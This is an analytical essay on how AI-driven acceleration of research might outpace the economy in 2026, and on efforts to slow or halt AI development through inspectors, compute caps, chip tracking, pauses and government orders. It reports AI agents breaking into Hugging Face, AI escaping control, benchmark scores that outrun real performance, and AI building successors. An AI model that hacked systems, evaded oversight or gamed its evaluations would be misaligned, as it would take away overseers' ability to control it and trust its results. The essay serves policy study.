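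To show how this would affect decisions, the essay imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster, with people still thinking at their usual speed. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

The weakest step in the argument goes from research effort to technology. Thirteen times as much effort doesn't produce thirteen times as many discoveries if ideas get harder to find or experiments take time. The growth rates also come from early 2025 and describe how much AI labour companies can run, which matters only once AI can replace human researchers.

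The first stage of such an acceleration could be hard for outsiders to see. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects companies to automate AI research "almost entirely behind closed doors", and compares the public to someone on a pavement who hardly notices the difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300. Outsiders could likewise have missed the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic.

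### The case that the economy comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research together. More machinery and equipment per worker accounted for about half of the growth. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company that could automate work would earn far more from automating other work than from automating research.

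Epoch AI also argues that research jobs require most of the same skills as ordinary jobs, such as using equipment, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a long project on course. AI with these skills could already have taken over many simpler jobs. If AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, automated researchers will soon run short of chips. Getting more would require AI throughout the chip industry and its suppliers, as well as money to pay for the chips. Epoch AI therefore expects everybody to notice waves of automation before AI transforms science.

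Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case to Patel in 2025. They were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so this view also suited their business.

The figures on past research are weak evidence about whether science or the economy will change first. They come from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and they show where most of the value comes from, which may not be where the change begins. Epoch AI also argues that companies underinvest in research because others get most of the benefit. That applies less to AI research, because a company that finds a better training method gets a better model to use and sell. AI research also involves hardly any of the physical work that makes other sciences hard to automate.

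Reed (2026) gives a better argument for the second order in *The Goodhart Singularity*. AI gets good at what it can practise, but most jobs lack the records it would need to practise on. The internet holds a great deal of working code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company from these would be like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Simulations can't easily replace the missing records, because nobody knows what customers or voters will choose until they choose it. Reed points out that on one coding test, the people who maintain real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre could keep raising its scores on tests like this while its real-world performance lagged behind them.

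Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has a similar worry. According to Zhang in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), when Millidge was asked why an intelligence explosion might still not have happened by 2036, he suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark but never quite manage to do the same in the real world.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so research can keep accelerating even if AI gets little better at running a warehouse.

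Whether the broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 produces an acceleration, and the carry-over shrinks by 0.3% with each 1% gain in software efficiency. The figure for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is too low for them to accelerate. Compared with the start, by the time software is ten times as efficient, algorithms are improving about 1.6 times as fast, but broad capabilities are growing about a fifth more slowly.

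Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. But they call the clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. A narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples while it works, which could quickly make it broad. Reed doubts this, because researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

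If this model is right, companies could have AI that speeds up its own development long before it could manage a large business. Reed suggests that the growing attention to what companies do with AI internally may be misplaced, but an AI system doesn't need broad capabilities to escape control. Hacking is a narrow skill that a computer can score, and agents with little ability to manage a business broke into Hugging Face in July. Paul Christiano thinks people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

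### Mathematics

Mathematics has changed faster in 2026 than any other field of research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the pace was about 16 times as fast. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

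The cost was also low. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost roughly $400,000 to $4 million.

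The October results have had no noticeable effect on the wider economy. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. This is what we should expect if the acceleration is narrow. The acceleration also happened inside two companies, on models that outsiders could not use, and the public learned of it when the companies chose to publish.

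However, mathematics is the easiest case for AI. AI research falls between mathematics and biology, because its experiments need expensive computing power but no laboratory. The mathematics results therefore show that one field can get far ahead of the economy, and they make it more plausible that AI research could be next.

### Laboratory sciences

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a much smaller speed-up in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development and particle physics. It bases this prediction on how those fields work and gives no measurements.

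Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in a US survey of occupations and judged that AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including writing papers and grant applications. If every task took the same amount of time and AI did those six instantly, a scientist would work 1.75 times as fast, which gives a rough limit on the speedup from abstract reasoning alone.

The list predates agents that can work for many hours without help. AI now looks able to do four more of the tasks at least partly, such as planning studies and investigating the causes of diseases. The remaining four are mostly physical: handling toxic materials, testing the effects of drugs, preparing tissue samples and operating instruments. If AI did ten of the 14 tasks instantly, a scientist would work 3.5 times as fast. That would transform medicine, but it is a much smaller change than the one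 in mathematics.

The calculation concerns how fast one scientist works, but a field can also progress by doing more work at once. AI could suggest better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail, even if each trial takes as long as before. Anthropic expects AI to make clinical trials more productive and thinks capable robots might quickly follow automated AI research. A laboratory with these robots could run day and night. But somebody would have to build the robots first, which would give people outside the AI companies time to see the change coming.

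### Business

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

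These surveys sample different firms and ask different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. All of them count firms that use AI, so a company where AI does half the work counts the same as one where it only writes a newsletter. Still, none of their results suggest that AI has already transformed the economy.

Slow change in business is weak evidence against fast change in research. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence within a few years, doesn't think a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Progress inside the AI companies may even be speeding up while their revenue growth slows. Part of Patel's interview with Christiano is about why this would happen, if METR is right that AI progress has doubled in speed.

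Weak sales could eventually slow research, because companies need money for chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of their money from investors rather than customers. As long as investors expect large profits later, one company's computing power can grow without much change in the whole economy. Erdil is probably right that a long acceleration needs a lot of investment, but some of that investment can arrive before the automation that is meant to repay it.

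Profit is also a poor measure of dependence. Suppose every insurer uses AI to handle claims and dismisses its claims staff. Competition then forces them to pass the savings on to customers, so profits return to their earlier level. The insurers would truthfully report no effect on profit, although none could process a claim if the AI stopped. A better survey question would be how long a firm could keep operating without AI.

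### What each order means for control

Evidence from 2026 suggests that science will change before the economy, at least for the next few years. AI has sped up mathematics enormously and AI research at Anthropic about twofold, while most businesses report little change. The case is weaker for later years, because a shortage of chips or real-world experience could hold research back until the economy catches up.

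| | AI research speeds up first | The economy changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it coming | Company staff and the few outsiders they admit | Nearly everyone, through jobs, prices and visible failures |
| Who pays if the AI stops | Mainly the companies and their investors | Hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on it |
| Who could act in time | Executives, boards and governments with access to the companies | Legislatures, courts, regulators and voters |
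| What people need beforehand | Outside inspectors, reports on unreleased models and authority to halt a training run | Manual ways to run essential services and limits on what AI may decide alone |
| How control could fail | Nobody outside knows that there is a decision to make | People know, but can't afford to decide against the AI |

People could also face both problems in turn. An acceleration that began in secret would eventually produce systems that businesses badly wanted and might adopt within months. People would then come to depend on these systems without the years of experience that make the second order safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards are possible only in advance. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it, but a rival that is already far ahead has little reason to agree.

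### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways that events could go from here, and they differ in how much the order matters.

In the first scenario, AI stops improving and today's systems spread through the economy. Even then, Anthropic expects a company of 100 people to do the work of 1,000. It also points out that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, faster than anyone could repair them. People would have the most time to adapt in this scenario. The main danger to control would be that they come to depend on AI systems, though they would have had years to study them. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off yet.

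In the second future, AI does most of the development work, but people still choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks events are probably heading this way, and METR's assessment is consistent with that. Control would depend on whether people could still properly judge the results as the volume grew. It would also matter who the 100 people were. Anthropic mentions that a government could use such efficiency to watch an entire population.

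In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and computing power sets the pace. Anthropic is less certain that alignment would hold in this future than in the others. It suggests that well-aligned systems might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the alignment problem. That would be welcome, but people would then be relying on AI to stop development, having failed to keep the power to stop it themselves.

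The company sells AI, so it has an interest in predicting that AI will make its customers very productive. But it also writes that it might be impossible to build tools that show whether alignment is improving or getting worse, an admission unlikely to help it sell AI.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI system ever disobeyed. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation has a good reason to replace people, and each replacement weakens people's bargaining power. These changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state funded by taxes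 on those companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Workers could lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work, even if they become much richer. Epoch AI estimates that 1% less labour reduces US output by about 0.6%. At that rate, a strike by a tenth of all workers today would cut output by about 6%. If AI later did nine tenths of the work and could do the rest almost as well, the same strike would remove only 1% of the labour and cut output by about 0.6%.

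Pensioners do no paid work and still have a great deal of political influence, which shows that votes and property can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the state depends on those workers. We have no experience of a country where almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

If AI systems do what their owners ask, influence passes to the owners rather than to the AIs. The problem then looks like one of inequality, which governments know how to reduce through taxes and shared ownership. But competition limits how much the AIs' obedience helps, because an owner who overrules good advice from an AI will tend to lose to a rival who follows it. Over time, the owners too may be approving decisions they don't understand.

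The best reason for hope is that people would probably see it happening. Epoch AI expects large-scale job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms the world, while people still have votes and most of their economic power. This applies only if the economy changes before science does. If science changes first, the systems could arrive all at once, already good enough to replace most workers. Voters might also ask for income rather than control, and a generous income would leave them comfortable but dependent on an economy they no longer direct.

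Nobody has measured this kind of loss, but it can't have gone far when only a quarter of businesses use AI. Mathematicians already face a small version of the choice. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject, and recognizes that the alternative is to let AI understand and apply the new results as well. People will need years to read hundreds of difficult papers, and waiting for them will slow the field. A company or government that wants to keep the ability to work without AI will also have to move more slowly. Keeping that ability is easiest now, while most of the people who know how to do the work are still doing it.

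## Evidence on whether AI development can be slowed or stopped

A society that can still work without AI can switch off the systems it already has. Keeping control through an intelligence explosion would also require the ability to stop companies from building the next ones. Several groups have worked out how this could be done, and in 2026 the US government and OpenAI each paused some AI work for a few weeks.

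### Reports, inspectors and speed limits

The mildest proposal would let AI research continue but make it more transparent. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how they supervise it and what goes wrong. Governments could also place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants.

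A government could then restrict the research itself. It could let a company continue only with proper monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres and require some automated research systems to run on networks with no outside connection.

A single country could adopt these measures, and inspectors need no new technology to read a company's records. The speed limit is harder to implement because it requires a reliable measure of capability. METR could already give only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for the time horizon of a model from April.

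### An international halt

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prevent the training of even models far behind today's best. People could keep using existing AI.

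To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running an existing model or training a new one.

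The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the rest would fail without it, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs that small. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

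Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the research. After that, they argue, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection. METR's October assessment suggests that this point is near or has already passed at Anthropic, where AI seems to account for most of a doubling in pace. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could make it ineffective. They acknowledge that no government yet has the will to adopt it, so they propose building up to it in stages.

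### A verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends that governments follow a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo adds that AI companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the adjustable values that make up a trained model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could make such a deal:

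1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.
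4. They set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human minds, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them at any time. This software would be the closest thing to Turing's power switch in any of these plans.

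The missing 1.5% of chips limits how long the deal can last. The forecasters calculate that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, but that depends on algorithms improving slowly. If efficiency kept tripling every year, in just under four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips can do now. In a forum discussion, one critic objected that the scenario doesn't stop researchers from finding and publishing a much more efficient method. Others replied that it includes substantial efforts to slow such progress.

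Full openness about research would help outsiders check that a company hasn't built secret loyalties into its models, but it would also give a hidden project the newest methods. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee likes the idea but points out that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects people to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario explains in detail how each government would see the other's chips but gives them no procedure for making decisions, which they would need whenever they disagreed about raising the ceiling.

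### Why training is harder to verify than missiles

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors verify the destruction. Anthropic cites this treaty as evidence that a verified pause in AI development is possible in principle, but considers even detecting a violation much harder for AI than for other technologies.

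A pause on AI training would probably be harder to enforce than a limit on nuclear missiles. Inspectors would have to know what chips are computing, not just where they are, because the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, in the same building and with much the same equipment. Hidden chips can also do more every year as algorithms improve, while a hidden missile remains one missile. Cheating could also bring a larger advantage. A few extra warheads make little difference when both sides have thousands, but a company or country that secretly kept training during a pause could come out of it in the lead.

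Experience with arms control is more useful for counting AI chips than for checking what they are used for. Leading AI developers need thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, and their largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. Research is much harder to track, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard even if inspectors have sealed the data centres.

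Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems, and the trust they needed, took decades to build, and that AI won't allow that much time. Treaties also end. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Astral Codex Ten concludes that any AI deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal when a country has broken a promise but can't give it a reason to keep the promise as technology and leaders change. Each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips.

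How much verification helps depends on what each side wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even when the other cooperates. If the comparison is right, proof that a rival has stopped only makes racing more tempting, so a deal needs penalties. But Anthropic says it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. For a company that really prefers a joint pause to winning the race, good verification could be nearly enough. Nobody knows which of these situations the American and Chinese governments think they are in.

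### What the companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its longstanding promise not to begin training a model until it was sure its safeguards would be good enough. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. A company's promise to stop is therefore weak protection if the company can withdraw it as competition increases.

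In June, Anthropic said it would expect to pause alongside its rivals. It added that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes, but it proposed none of these. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a week earlier, and some observers suspected the statement was meant to stir up interest. Days after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

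On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the joint statement that Clark reproduced. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Almost a quarter of the signatures (267) are anonymous in a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so at least some of the people who run the research agree that they lack a way to slow it together. Employees could also slow their own companies by refusing to work, but this power shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

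The clearest case of a company stopping some of its AI development is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company continued smaller training runs throughout and fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model's development because of what the model could do in a cyberattack.

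A company can therefore stop its own training very quickly, including work on models that outsiders have never seen. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again. On 7 August it decided that its Astra model might have reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest risk level in its safety policy. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. The new controls may have been good enough, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment of them.

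Companies have also resisted giving that decision to others. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits, including in Massachusetts.

### What governments have done

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the order came from the Commerce Department. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

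This is the best evidence that a government can stop an AI system, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the right system to stop. Stopping this one took about a day. As Anthropic understood it, officials were worried about one way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined the technique and found that it exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that the same standard would block nearly every new model in the industry.

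The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a strained fit for such an order, and the government had withdrawn the rule that would have covered model weights directly. A company that challenged the order in court might have kept its models running until the case was decided.

The Trump administration then put pressure on OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing leading models. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, as *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. Just Security adds that the government couldn't lawfully require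 licences without authority from an existing or new statute.

The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A secret rule may still delay a release, but it can't reassure a rival company or country that everyone faces the same limits.

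On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. If Burnham succeeds, governments will agree on principles a few months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Someone would still have to turn those principles into inspections and a power to halt AI development.

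### The gap over internal systems

An intelligence explosion would start with systems that companies use themselves, so a power to block releases could have no effect on it. The actions taken in 2026 differ greatly in how far they apply to what a company does internally.

| Action | What it stopped | How quickly | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June | Customers' use of two models, for 19 days | About a day | Barred foreign staff from two models, with no stated limit on training |
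| US pressure on OpenAI, June | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | Before the release | No known limit on internal use |
| OpenAI's own pause, July and August | Some training and research runs | Immediately for some runs | Direct, but OpenAI decided what to include |
| Outside assessors, October and November | Nothing | Not applicable | Can see some internal work but can't halt it |
| Manchester Compact, November | Nothing so far | Talks planned for 2027 | Depends on terms that nobody has agreed |

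The June order affected research at Anthropic because foreign employees could not use the two models. A longer ban might have slowed the company considerably. But a ban like this slows research by removing people from it, so it has less effect as AI does more of the work. A laboratory where agents ran most experiments could continue with a small American staff.

The outside assessors come closest to the inspectors that Chan and colleagues propose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what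 they publish and ask them to delay publication.

The assessors have access only with the company's permission, unlike bank examiners, who work for a government that can punish the bank. They could discover that AI had begun to design its own successors and perhaps tell the public, but they couldn't order a halt. Anthropic has already dropped one check that METR planned to make. Even so, the arrangement took only months to set up and gives outsiders access that no law currently guarantees.

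The laws leave this gap because they mostly concern models that companies release. Chan and colleagues find that rules such as California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers who sponsored three of the strongest state laws called the summer's incidents a warning. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reports, power to investigate and more information about internal systems in place before the next major incident.

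### What slowing down would cost

AI may help cure diseases, and if it is delayed, people would die waiting for those cures. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million additional deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.075 percentage points. For a 30-year halt, the figure is 2.25 points, more than a fifth of the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues use as their example. This estimate counts only people now alive and assumes that each year of delay leads to the same number of deaths. It suggests that a short pause is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly, but that a halt of decades must reduce it much more.

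A slowdown might delay the benefits less than this if AI as capable as the best human minds could supply most of them. Plan A relies on that, and its supporters hope for a cancer cure by 2035. Scher and colleagues would stop AI development well short of that level and accept the loss. During a slowdown, the world would still face dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten, these would outweigh the risk from AI if the delay lasted too long.

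Slowing AI development would also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A general slowdown would cost far more because, according to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Many voters' savings would fall long before they saw any benefit.

Politicians most often object that rivals would catch up. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Anthropic agrees that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. These estimates support Bessent's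 case against a long American pause, but not against short ones such as OpenAI's two-week pause, which used up about a thirteenth of the estimated six-month lead.

Bessent also assumes that China would refuse a deal. Plan A suggests that China might accept one, because a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States would give something up, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. A halt also can't recall models that have already spread. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so each month of delay in reaching an agreement leaves more capable systems beyond its reach.

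Whoever can halt AI research can misuse that power. The government has not published its June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders cannot check its reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that safety was not the main reason, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The James Madison Institute warns that a White House that can block a company's products could demand political concessions in return, including control over the models' output.

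An international halt would create even more such powers, since it involves tracking researchers and supervising the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse, because they expect that without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process takes time, but during an intelligence explosion a new system might arrive every two weeks. Legislators could reduce this conflict by writing the grounds for a halt into law beforehand, allowing an immediate halt of a few days, and requiring a court to approve a longer one.
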